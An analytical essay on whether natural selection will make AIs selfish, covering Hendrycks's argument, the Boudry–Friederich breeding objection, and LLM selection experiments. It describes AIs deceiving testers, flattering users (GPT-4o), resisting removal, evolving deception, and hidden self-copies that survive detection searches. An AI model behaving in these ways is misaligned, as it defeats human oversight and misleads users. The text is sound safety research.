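Many who welcome succession and many who fear it expect competition to bring it about. In March 2023 Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation in California, gave the most detailed account of how this would happen. Nobody knows how engineers will build future AIs, so he looked at the conditions that will decide which AIs people copy and which they abandon. He argued that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development and that it tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AIs will be selfish, even if some developers manage to build unselfish ones.

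### Many AIs, copied unequally

Lewontin's conditions require variation, and Hendrycks expects AIs to vary a great deal. An army and a carmaker want different things from an AI, and several different models working together usually make fewer mistakes than one. To show what it would take to avoid variation, he describes a scenario he considers highly improbable. In it, a laboratory called OpenMind is the only one to discover how to make human-level AI, it sells the method so cheaply that nobody bothers to develop a rival, and its researchers stay honest however powerful they become.

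The inheritance condition is easier to satisfy. A company can copy a model, adjust it, or train a new one with the old one's data and design, and rivals can imitate its behaviour. Fitness will differ too, because people will use more of the AIs that are cheap and accurate, and will keep those that are hard to remove. If a firm can easily switch off one AI but has built another into its daily operations, the second is more likely to be running in ten years.

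Hendrycks wrote that once Lewontin's conditions hold, the only question left is how strong selection will be. That depends on how quickly AIs change, how much they differ and how hard their owners compete. But the conditions also hold for many harmless things, including his own examples of languages, musical genres and car designs. He explained that many such things are not agents, cannot exist without people, or hardly compete with them. The danger therefore comes from what AIs might be able to do, and meeting these conditions does not show that they will be able to do it.

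### Why people would stop choosing

People could still prefer safe AIs, as a farmer can prefer docile cattle. Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, an article for *Time*, described how they might lose that freedom. In its example, a chief executive lets an AI draft emails, and after months without a mistake gives it the whole inbox and then access to the bank accounts. Later the executive gives it open-ended instructions, such as to design the next product. Firms that restrict their AIs fall behind, so the executive hands over still more, until they are chief executive in name only.

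Because of this pressure, Hendrycks saw little point in separating natural from artificial selection. If a manager picks whichever AI keeps the firm competitive, the market has in effect determined the choice. On this view, nearly all commercial AI development is already natural selection. *The Selfish Machine*, a philosophical reply, presents the opposing view that intelligent buyers could keep selecting for obedience even in a ruthless market.

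In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside offered the histories of two companies as evidence. OpenAI began in 2015 as a non-profit meant to be free of the need for financial returns. In 2019 it set up a profit-making arm with capped profits to raise money and keep up with richer rivals. Some of its safety-minded staff left to found Anthropic, which later concluded that it had to sell products too. The example shows that competition can change what a company does despite its founders' intentions, but not that either company's AIs became more selfish as a result.

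Armies face the same pressure with more at stake. Hendrycks and colleagues imagined leaders who believe that giving weapons more autonomy carries a 10% risk of losing control of them, which might wipe out humanity, and that refusing carries a 99% risk of losing a war. If automating would prevent defeat, it looks worthwhile to anyone who thinks extinction is less than about ten times as bad as losing (0.99 / 0.10 = 9.9). That judgement is strange, because extinction would kill the leaders' own people too, but leaders who expect defeat to destroy their country may well make it. If both sides automate and each runs a separate 10% risk, the chance that at least one loses control is 19%. The figures are invented, but the Cold War offers a precedent. President Kennedy reportedly put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, though neither side had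 wanted to be in that position.

### What "selfish" means

Hendrycks illustrated selfishness with lions. A lioness with young cubs is less ready to mate, so males often kill cubs fathered by other males. These killings account for about a quarter of cub deaths. A gene that made males care for every cub would soon become rare. The lions need not intend to spread their genes, and Hendrycks thought that selfish AIs would not need such an intention either.

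His main example for AIs compares one ordered never to break the law with another ordered not to get caught. The second can do everything the first can, and can also break the law when it expects to get away with it. Suppose an illegal scheme would earn $1 million if undetected and cost $10 million in fines if detected. With a 5% chance of detection, the scheme is worth $450,000 on average, and the less scrupulous AI gets ahead. With a 10% chance, the scheme loses $100,000 on average, so that AI avoids it and earns the same as its law-abiding rival. Strict enforcement can therefore remove the advantage of being unscrupulous, but being unscrupulous becomes a disadvantage only if the AI misjudges its chances or customers refuse to deal with it.

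Hendrycks defined selfish behaviour as behaviour that increases one's own propagation, often at the expense of others, whatever the intention. By this definition, an AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless behaves selfishly, even if it has no concept of a person. An AI also behaves selfishly if users refuse to delete it because it is charming or imitates a dead relative, or if it helps to build systems too complicated for people to run without it.

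Under this definition, Hendrycks doesn't have to show that AIs have motives or feelings, and anyone can look for selfishness in what AIs do. But the definition also makes one of his two main claims very easy to satisfy. Anything that displaces something else by spreading counts as selfish, and people can believe that successful products do this without a theory of AI. The power loom was selfish in this sense, and so were the watches that Butler expected to replace clocks.

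In the frightening part of his conclusion, Hendrycks uses "selfish" more narrowly, for AIs that deceive people, seek power and resist being switched off. In an appendix, he concedes that selfishness need not involve collusion, power-seeking or self-preservation. An agent might spread its information better by giving up resources to its offspring, or by sacrificing itself for others like it. Evidence that AIs are taking jobs is therefore weak evidence that they will lie. Hendrycks does offer a separate argument for deception: people reward AIs for answers that seem right to them, so an AI that knows more than its judges can gain by telling them what they already believe. *Evolutionary Pressures*, a section of a textbook on AI safety, blurs the distinction when it warns of "selfish" systems "optimised for ensuring their own reproduction", which describes something far more single-minded than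 a program that does the accounts.

The definition also mixes two kinds of loss. When biologists say that one lion gains at another's expense, they mean that the other leaves fewer cubs, but a worker who loses a job to an AI loses wages. Lost wages become a loss in the biologist's sense only if the worker can no longer afford to live or raise children, which depends on pensions, land prices and politics as much as on the AI.

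### Why cooperation might not help

Animals often help each other, and Hendrycks considered whether their reasons for doing so would also protect people from AIs. One reason is reciprocity, in which an animal helps another that is likely to return the favour, or gains a reputation that brings help from others. He pointed out that people rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them. In lecture slides from 2024, he applied the same reasoning to trade with people, which he argued would lose its value to AIs as they became more advanced.

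Another reason is kinship. The biologist W. D. Hamilton showed that a gene for helping relatives spreads when

r × b > c

where r measures how closely the two animals are related, b is the benefit to the one that receives help and c is the cost to the helper, both counted in offspring. For a full sister r is one half, so help pays if it gains her more than twice what the helper loses. If r is close to zero, almost no benefit is large enough. (Hendrycks states the inequality the wrong way round, but his conclusion follows from the correct version.) People are far more closely related to cows than to AIs, he wrote, and would not like AIs to treat them as people treat cows.

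Hamilton's rule concerns whether helping spreads the helper's own information. An AI that has learned from human writing shares a great deal of information with people, which is why Moravec could call machines the children of human minds. But the AI already holds that writing, so it gains no copies by keeping the writers alive.

Hendrycks argues that selection between groups would not protect humans either. A group whose members cooperate can beat one whose members don't, but a mixed group of AIs and humans that had to wait for its humans would lose to a group of AIs alone. Cooperation within a group also need not extend to outsiders, as with chimpanzees, which cooperate within their own troop but attack other troops without mercy.

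The remaining hope is that clever AIs would reason their way to morality. Hendrycks doubted this, partly because a moral AI might still be bad for people. An AI that followed Immanuel Kant's ethics might never lie to people or kill them, yet not care whether their lives went well. The philosopher John Rawls proposed that people choose a society's rules without knowing their own position in it, so that they would protect the worst off. Hendrycks observed that people who try this thought experiment seldom consider that they might be a cow, and AIs might leave people out in the same way.

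Except for the point about morality, these arguments all assume that AIs no longer need people. While people own the computers, supply the electricity and pay for the services, an AI that treats people badly risks losing all three, so reciprocity protects them fairly well. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity will work for as long as humans can benefit AIs, but he does not estimate how long that will be.

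### The remedies

Hendrycks expected no single safeguard to be enough. He compared his proposals to slices of Swiss cheese, each with holes, stacked so that each is likely to stop what gets through the one before.

One layer is the objectives that developers use in training, which easily go wrong. In 1908 a dog in Paris received a steak for pulling a drowning child from the Seine. It went on to rescue more children, until people realised that it was pushing them in. To keep an AI from pursuing one goal too far, Hendrycks suggested that it simulate a "moral parliament", in which each ethical theory has delegates in proportion to how likely people think it is to be true. If a theory that seeks the greatest total happiness had 40% of the delegates, and Kant's theory and one based on virtue had 30% each, the happiness delegates alone could not vote to replace humanity with happier machines. They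 might instead agree to keep people alive if the others agreed to make those people's lives as good as possible. But if the happiness delegates had 51% and a simple majority decided, they would not need to bargain.

Good objectives cannot rule out deception, because an AI might behave well only while someone is testing it. Volkswagen did this with exhaust emissions, using software that changed how its engines ran during official tests. Hendrycks therefore proposed checks inside the AI, such as an artificial conscience, a separate module that examines each action the AI is considering and blocks immoral ones. He also wanted researchers to learn to read neural networks well enough to find dishonest plans. An AI might still deceive its inspectors by first deceiving itself. He illustrated self-deception with a survey in which 94% of academics placed themselves in the top half of their field,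 presumably sincerely in most cases.

The last layer is institutions. Hendrycks wanted governments to regulate AI as they regulate aircraft, and to cooperate internationally so that no country felt forced to cut corners on safety. He also proposed a "Leviathan", an alliance of AIs, with human help, that would act together against any AI that tried to dominate. He took the model from the anthropologist Christopher Boehm, who argued that early humans kept bullies in check by ganging up on them. Moravec's police clauses, which obliged robot companies to act jointly against a lawbreaker, would have worked similarly. The Leviathan would fail if one AI became stronger than all the rest together, or if its members combined against people. Hendrycks also advised against giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because people could no longer decide which AIs to keep if AIs had rights.

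Some of these layers depend more on the others. If a conscience, honesty or careful objectives stop an AI from doing profitable things, then by Hendrycks's own argument AIs without them will spread faster. Such restraints can last only if some institution imposes them on every competitor or customers insist on them. This is presumably why he ended by urging companies and countries to cooperate on an unprecedented scale to "extinguish competitive pressures". Without that cooperation, his other proposals would mostly delay the problem.

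Hendrycks suggested that developers might make people valuable to AIs by programming the AIs so that they cannot function or spread unless people are doing well. This is close to Butler's bargain of 1863, in which machines treat people well because they need them. Hendrycks did not expect such a need to arise by itself, and thought that AIs might eventually evolve a way around one that engineers had created.

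### Likeness and inheritance

The table compares his argument with four older ones.

| | Butler | Marshall | Moravec | Dyson | Hendrycks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of change | machines advance far faster than animals | not discussed | culture evolves far faster than DNA | copying speeds up as networks spread | millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime |
| Reproduction | people help, as bees help clover | a machine makes others, with accidental differences | machines eventually build and improve each other | code spreads through computers that people run | any resemblance between versions is enough |
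| Why people give way | owners who refuse better machines go bankrupt | people play no part | robot firms do the work more cheaply and outbid people | code makes life more comfortable | firms and armies that hold back lose |
| Animals compared with people | horses and dogs | none | South American marsupials | single cells inside a body | gorillas and cows |
| Fate of people | well-kept servants | not discussed | pensioners, later absorbed or simulated | parts of a larger organism | second-class species, perhaps extinct |

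The resemblances are close enough to suggest borrowing, but none of the 87 references in Hendrycks's paper is to Butler, Marshall, Moravec or Dyson. The longer list in the *Overview* omits them too, although the *Overview* does quote Wassily Leontief, the economist who compared workers with horses. Hendrycks could easily have found the four earlier writers, since Taylor and Dorin had published a history of such ideas in 2018. He may also have met their ideas indirectly through Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, which he cites and which reproduces Moravec's picture of human abilities as a landscape that rising computer power gradually floods. The citation does not prove that he took any of these ideas from the book.

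The influences he acknowledges come from biology and anthropology. According to Analytics India Magazine's *The Darwinian Tale of AI Ruling The World*, he was inspired by the philosopher Daniel Dennett's *Darwin's Dangerous Idea*, which applied natural selection far beyond living things, and Boehm's *Moral Origins*. By contrast, George Dyson clearly drew on Butler, since he took the title of the 1863 letter for his book and, as the blog Rough Type mentions, quoted from it. The most likely explanation for the other resemblances is that several people read Darwin, or writers who followed him, looked at the machines of their day and drew similar conclusions.

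Hendrycks goes furthest on speed. He imagines AIs that modify themselves hundreds or thousands of times an hour, and a thousand changes an hour for 80 years would come to about 700 million. But selection also depends on finding out which change is better. Customers cannot show a preference in the 3.6 seconds before the next version arrives, so an automatic test or another AI would have to choose. Butler's machines had to satisfy buyers, which slowed their evolution but kept people involved.

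He avoids the problem of reproduction that troubled the others, because his argument only needs new versions to resemble old ones. It requires neither Butler's bumblebee nor von Neumann's self-copying machine. That resemblance is enough for selection, but not for the darkest of his outcomes. He wrote that AI evolution, unlike the evolution of technology or governments, "can go on without us", and for that AIs would also have to run mines, chip factories and power stations by themselves.

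Hendrycks stated Lewontin's conditions explicitly and supported them with the Price equation, which none of the four earlier writers had done, though the machines Marshall imagined in 1867 met the conditions. Hendrycks's claim about character is more original. Butler's letter described machines without jealousy or avarice, and although the fictional author in *Erewhon* distrusted their moral sense, he gave no reason why selection would make it worse. Marshall thought selection might lead machines to develop sympathy. Moravec expected his space-dwelling companies to deal honestly with each other because they would live long and remember cheats. Hendrycks can accept much of this, since he too expects AIs to cooperate with each other, but he adds an explanation of why their sympathy would not extend to people.

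A military race is not a cause of succession in any of the four older accounts either, but the idea was not new in 2023. Philip K. Dick built a story on it in 1953, and Farmer and Belin worried about self-reproducing weapons in 1990. Hendrycks explained why leaders might accept the danger even if they understood it.

### An argument older than computers

A sheep farmer argued in 1863 that machines would displace people, and a novelist repeated the argument in 1879. One could therefore object that it cannot rest on evidence about present AI, and that people who now support it with details about neural networks must believe it for some other reason, perhaps a dislike of artificial minds or a feeling that clever things always push out less clever ones.

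Much of this is right about Hendrycks, who used the details of modern AI mainly as illustrations. He saw the generality of his argument as a strength, writing that people predicted eclipses before they understood gravity and that Darwin described natural selection before anyone knew about DNA. But astronomers predicted eclipses from long records of earlier ones, and nobody has a record of earlier successions by machines. Darwin is a better comparison because he reasoned from variation and competition that anyone could observe, although he was explaining existing species, not forecasting new ones.

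The complaint would also apply to the opposite view. In 1879 Eliot's Trost was confident that machines would stop when people stopped, and some people still are. The age of that opinion doesn't show that they hold it for bad reasons.

The best reply is to separate the claim that succession is possible from the claim that it is likely. General premises about competition and copying can support the claim that it is possible, and a careful reader in 1863 could have accepted that. Whether it is likely depends on facts that Butler could not have known. He could only ask whether an engine might one day hear a whistle for itself, and engineers have since built trains that run without a driver. Nobody has yet built a factory that reproduces itself without human help. Researchers can now measure whether buyers will pay extra for an obedient AI and whether governments will make them, which people in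 Butler's day could only speculate about.

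## Whether natural selection describes AI development: objections and evidence, 2023 to 2026

Butler wrote in 1863 that people select machines as farmers select livestock, and the main objection to Hendrycks starts from the same observation. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich make this objection in *The Selfish Machine*, circulated in 2024. They accept that AIs meet Lewontin's conditions, and that AIs left to compete and reproduce by themselves for many generations would probably seek power and resist being switched off. But they deny that commercial competition puts AIs in that situation, because people decide which models to build, copy and discard.

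### Breeding and blind selection

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of switching between two meanings of natural selection. They say he uses a broad meaning, which includes breeding, to show that AIs evolve, but needs a narrow one, selection that no intelligent being guides, to predict that they will become selfish. Dogs evolve by natural selection in the broad sense, as Lewontin defined it, because they vary, inherit their temperament and leave different numbers of offspring. Yet many breeds have become meek and obedient, because owners usually kill dogs that attack people or stop them from mating.

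Biologists usually call a species domesticated if people control its reproduction. By this standard, house cats are only partly domesticated, because most choose their own mates. AIs were fully domesticated when Boudry and Friederich wrote, because companies decided when to train a model, whether to release it and when to retire it.

Boudry and Friederich also use Godfrey-Smith's idea that a population can be more or less Darwinian. Most animals inherit their genes from one or two parents, with small random changes. But AI companies take ideas from many rivals at once, sometimes start a design over, and can partly predict what a change will do.

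Domesticated AIs can still be dangerous. Some breeders want vicious dogs, and an army may want an AI that is good at killing. Boudry and Friederich claim only that breeding does not produce selfishness by default.

Their objection does not affect much of the older case for succession. Tractors replaced horses on American farms because farmers found them useful, though no tractor had any drive to dominate. Butler's argument about the manufacturer and Moravec's about robot firms likewise require only that machines be useful. *Instrumental succession* makes a similar distinction between human minds, which evolved to serve reproduction, and engineered AIs, although its subject is the gradual transfer of agency to AI. The breeding objection counts most against Hendrycks's prediction that successful AIs will deceive people and seek power.

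### Breeders with rivals

Hendrycks had already argued that a manager who must pick the most competitive AI or go bankrupt is not really choosing. Boudry and Friederich answer that competition can reward safety. Airlines compete hard, and flying has become much safer. The bomb that destroyed a Pan Am aircraft over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious security failures, and the legal costs contributed to the airline's bankruptcy.

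But passengers who choose an airline could themselves die in a crash, and governments impose safety standards on every carrier. A company that uses an AI to mislead customers does not suffer the harm itself, so it has less reason to pay for an honest one. Boudry and Friederich concede that AI will be harder to regulate than aircraft or reactors, because it has so many uses and can fail in so many ways.

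In April 2026, the Hungarian evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the Belgian AI researcher Luc Steels joined the debate. *Evolvable AI* distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment and control weakens. It objected that Boudry and Friederich assume central control. Anyone can copy and alter a published model. Even if its maker selected for docility, a platform may later select for holding users' attention, or a criminal for evading filters.

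Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, replied that thousands of farmers bred medieval crops without a central plan. He thought breeders with different tastes would make it less likely that all AIs turn out selfish. He compared AIs designed to hold attention with cigarettes, whose harm comes from companies pursuing profit and not from blind evolution. That explanation is probably right, but the World Health Organization estimates that tobacco killed 100 million people in the twentieth century, so human control over a product's design does not do much to protect its users.

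### What breeders can see

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, pointed out that people can judge a complicated AI only by how it behaves, and so may miss rare catastrophic failures. Suppose a model fails badly in one conversation out of a million. A test of 100,000 conversations has less than a 10% chance of revealing the fault, but if the model handles 100 million conversations a day, it will fail in about 100 of them.

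Boudry, in *What Does AI Want?*, conceded that testers will probably see only an AI's outward traits, but noted that breeders worked this way for thousands of years. The breeders' ignorance of hidden traits sometimes had bad results. American breeders released the Lenape potato in 1967 because it made excellent crisps, and withdrew it in 1970 after researchers found too much of a natural poison in it.

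OpenAI made a similar mistake with GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. On 25 April 2025 it released an update that flattered users, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions. The company later explained that it had started using people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra reward in training, which weakened the signal that had limited flattery. Users in trials seemed to like the update. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it anyway, then began withdrawing it three days later.

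Nobody at OpenAI set out to make a model that flattered users. Many people approved answers they liked, and training strengthened whatever those answers had in common. But OpenAI also withdrew the model quickly, as Boudry and Friederich would expect of a breeder who notices a bad trait.

In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, some describing the old model as a friend, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying customers. Hendrycks had predicted that people would refuse to delete AIs that charmed them. Boudry has argued that a deployed language model has no interest in deceiving anyone because its future spread does not depend on its success. GPT-4o is a partial counterexample, since its manner helped to keep it in service, though it need not have intended this.

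OpenAI still decided to retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, when, by its own count, only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day. If OpenAI had let anyone download the model, its admirers could have kept it running without the company's consent.

### Selection experiments with language models

The GPT-4o case happened once and had no control group. Researchers have also run experiments in which they choose what to reward and see what evolves. An early example, *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024), used a giving game. Twelve AI agents start with 10 units each and play 12 rounds in changing pairs. One agent in each pair decides how much to give, and the other receives twice that amount. Agents alternate roles. If everybody always gave everything, they would finish with an average of 30,720 units, and if nobody gave, they would still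 have 10.

An agent that takes gifts and gives nothing gets ahead of its neighbours as long as they keep giving to it. The six richest agents survive each game. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and write their own, and the process runs for ten generations.

Agents built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet learned to give, although selection might be expected to favour misers, and they developed increasingly complex ways of punishing agents that did not give. Agents built on Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash scored lower, and those built on OpenAI's GPT-4o scored lowest and grew more distrustful over the generations. Results also varied between runs of the same model. All three models are now obsolete. The agents were also told that only the best would survive, so they could plan for selection.

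According to *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), an earlier study by Willis and colleagues also found a bias towards cooperation. Models wrote complete strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game from Axelrod's computer tournament. More successful strategies were more likely to leave copies, and cooperative ones usually took over. The 2026 paper raises the possibility that models with better reasoning will write more effective aggressive strategies.

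In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) removed the possibility of planning. Twenty agents, all running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, answered arithmetic problems for 25 rounds. They differed only in their written instructions, and nobody told them how the market worked or whether their answers were right. Each agent began with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. When an agent went bankrupt, a new one replaced it, using a reworded copy of the instructions of one of the five most profitable survivors.

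One market fined agents 500 units for each wrong answer. Another charged one unit for every token, or fragment of a word, that an agent wrote, with no fine for mistakes. In a third version, the researchers replaced two agents at random each round, so instructions varied and were passed on without selection. They ran each version ten times.

| Version | Correct answers, first round | Correct answers, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
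|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charge for length | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| No selection | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

In the market that charged agents for the length of their answers, an agent writing 309 tokens lost 209 units a round and went bankrupt in round five. Agents that wrote less lasted longer, but models get more arithmetic wrong when they skip the intermediate steps. Wrong answers spread, though no rule rewarded them, because short answers were cheaper and usually wrong. In eight of the ten runs, all the agents at the end descended from a single initial agent.

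Accuracy also rose by 29 points without selection, about half the rise in the market that fined mistakes. That increase was not statistically significant, but it suggests that the model rewording the instructions tended to make agents more careful anyway. If so, selection caused only part of the improvement, as Godfrey-Smith's point about directed variation implies.

The experiment supports Hendrycks on one point, because competition changed the agents' behaviour in a way that would harm customers, though no agent intended it. But the agents became careless rather than power-hungry, and a customer who checked the sums would have put the careless ones out of business. The researchers also controlled all the copying, so this was selective breeding with badly chosen criteria.

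*Evolving Deception* (2026) reports behaviour closer to what Hendrycks feared. In competitive tests of six language-model agents across 50 scenarios, deception emerged repeatedly as the agents revised their strategies. They also developed rationalisations that reconciled the deception with their safety training. As Pilgrim and colleagues point out, however, each agent rewrote its own instructions after reflecting on the results, so this was individual learning, not selection in a population.

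Commercial models have not all become more selfish. Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games. Over four generations, cooperation by OpenAI's models fell from 50.3% to 1.5%, while cooperation by Google's rose from 8.3% to 56.8%. If market pressure were pushing every developer towards selfish AIs, the two companies should have moved in the same direction. However, behaviour in laboratory games may be a poor guide to behaviour at work. The newest Google models also always stopped cooperating once nobody could punish them.

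### AIs that design their successors

Breeders would also lose some control if their animals designed their own offspring, as the AIs do in Harris's model. Suppose people triple the computing power of one AI's line in the first generation and then keep it the same. They give another line no increase at first, but its later designs impress them, so they double its computing power in each of the next four generations. After five generations, the first line has three times its original computing power and the second has sixteen times.

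People in this model therefore end up selecting AIs that are good at designing successors people will like, even if they judge each AI only on its present performance. Harris calls a line's long-run growth rate its lineage exponent. To avoid selecting for deceptive AIs, he suggests rewarding objective results instead of human impressions. That may help with deception, but answer length in Pilgrim's experiment was an objective measure and still led to bad arithmetic.

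OpenAI's agents already do a good deal of the company's research. Boudry and Friederich anticipated that AIs might direct their own evolution. They argued that this would not be blind selection either, because intelligent designers would be planning it, and they expect natural selection to matter less as intelligence increases. Yet people would have lost control of AI reproduction, and whether the AIs had planned their evolution might make little difference to anyone they displaced.

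Müller and his co-authors add that breeders have never selected for anything quite like intelligence. According to *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary of the paper by their institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, animal breeders chose traits that did not help animals escape human control. AI companies select for cognitive ability, which could help an AI deceive people. Boudry answers that chess computers have far surpassed grandmasters and are no harder to control. But a chess program can only choose a move, while companies now sell agents that write software and spend money.

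### Between domesticated and wild

Most participants in this debate agree that AI is still domesticated, but disagree about how close it is to becoming wild. Müller and his co-authors saw the Darwin Gödel Machine as a step towards an ecosystem, whereas Boudry considered it breeding because people still set its tests. In Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), the evolutionary biologist Rob Brooks agreed that modern AI meets the conditions for evolution, but thought its growing complexity was not yet evidence of a major transition like the origin of DNA.

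*Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (Rainey and Hochberg, 2025) returns to the idea that people and AI might evolve as a unit. According to a press release published by idw, a German science news service, whether this happens will depend less on technology than on how governments and institutions shape the relationship.

The clearest sign of wild selection would be AIs spreading against their makers' wishes. For instance, copies of a model might keep multiplying after a company withdrew it, or attempts to remove an AI might leave a growing population of versions that were harder to remove. Researchers have reported that some AI systems can already copy themselves without human help, though Müller and colleagues say that this ability is not yet a result of evolution. To evolve, the copies would also have to meet Lewontin's conditions, which ordinary computer viruses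 seldom do.

A simple calculation shows why partial control worries biologists. Suppose a million copies of an AI are running without permission, and ten of them are harder to detect. Each search removes 99% of the ordinary copies but only 90% of the harder-to-detect ones, and the survivors multiply twentyfold before the next search. The number of ordinary copies therefore falls by 80% each cycle, while the number of harder-to-detect copies doubles.

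| Searches so far | Ordinary copies | Harder-to-detect copies | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 10 | 1,000,010 |
| 1 | 200,000 | 20 | 200,020 |
| 3 | 8,000 | 80 | 8,080 |
| 5 | 320 | 320 | 640 |
| 7 | about 13 | 1,280 | about 1,290 |
| 10 | none | 10,240 | 10,240 |

By the seventeenth search there would be more than a million copies again, nearly all of them hard to detect. Bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics in much the same way. Müller and his co-authors conclude that human control over AI reproduction must be absolute and complete. By this arithmetic, less strict control would be enough, because if each search caught 96% of the hidden copies, each copy would leave fewer than one successor on average and they would die out. Health workers eradicated smallpox without vaccinating everyone, but the virus changed slowly and infected only humans. An AI that rewrote itself might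 soon produce a version that got past the searches.

If AIs escape, Boudry expects a long arms race that neither side wins for good, like the one against computer viruses, which has lasted decades. He thinks people would need tame AIs to hunt the feral ones. One of his readers added that feral dogs keep many of the traits their breeders chose, which suggests that an escaped AI might stay fairly docile at first. Müller and his co-authors are less reassured, because even the rabies virus, which has no intelligence, manipulates the animals it infects. Boudry still supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents.

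Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, proposed a way to detect risks earlier. Inspectors would check whether a system can copy itself, whether its instructions, memories or tools persist from one copy to the next, and whether anything makes them vary. They would also check what favors some versions over others, and what the system can reach, such as web browsers, cloud computers or robots. A system with all of these properties could evolve even if its makers never planned it.

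Rana and Singh would also require developers to record the descent of their most powerful agents, including changes to instructions, memories and tools as well as the models. In the table, the total falls through the first five searches while the number of hidden copies doubles each time, so anyone who counted only the total would think the searches were working.
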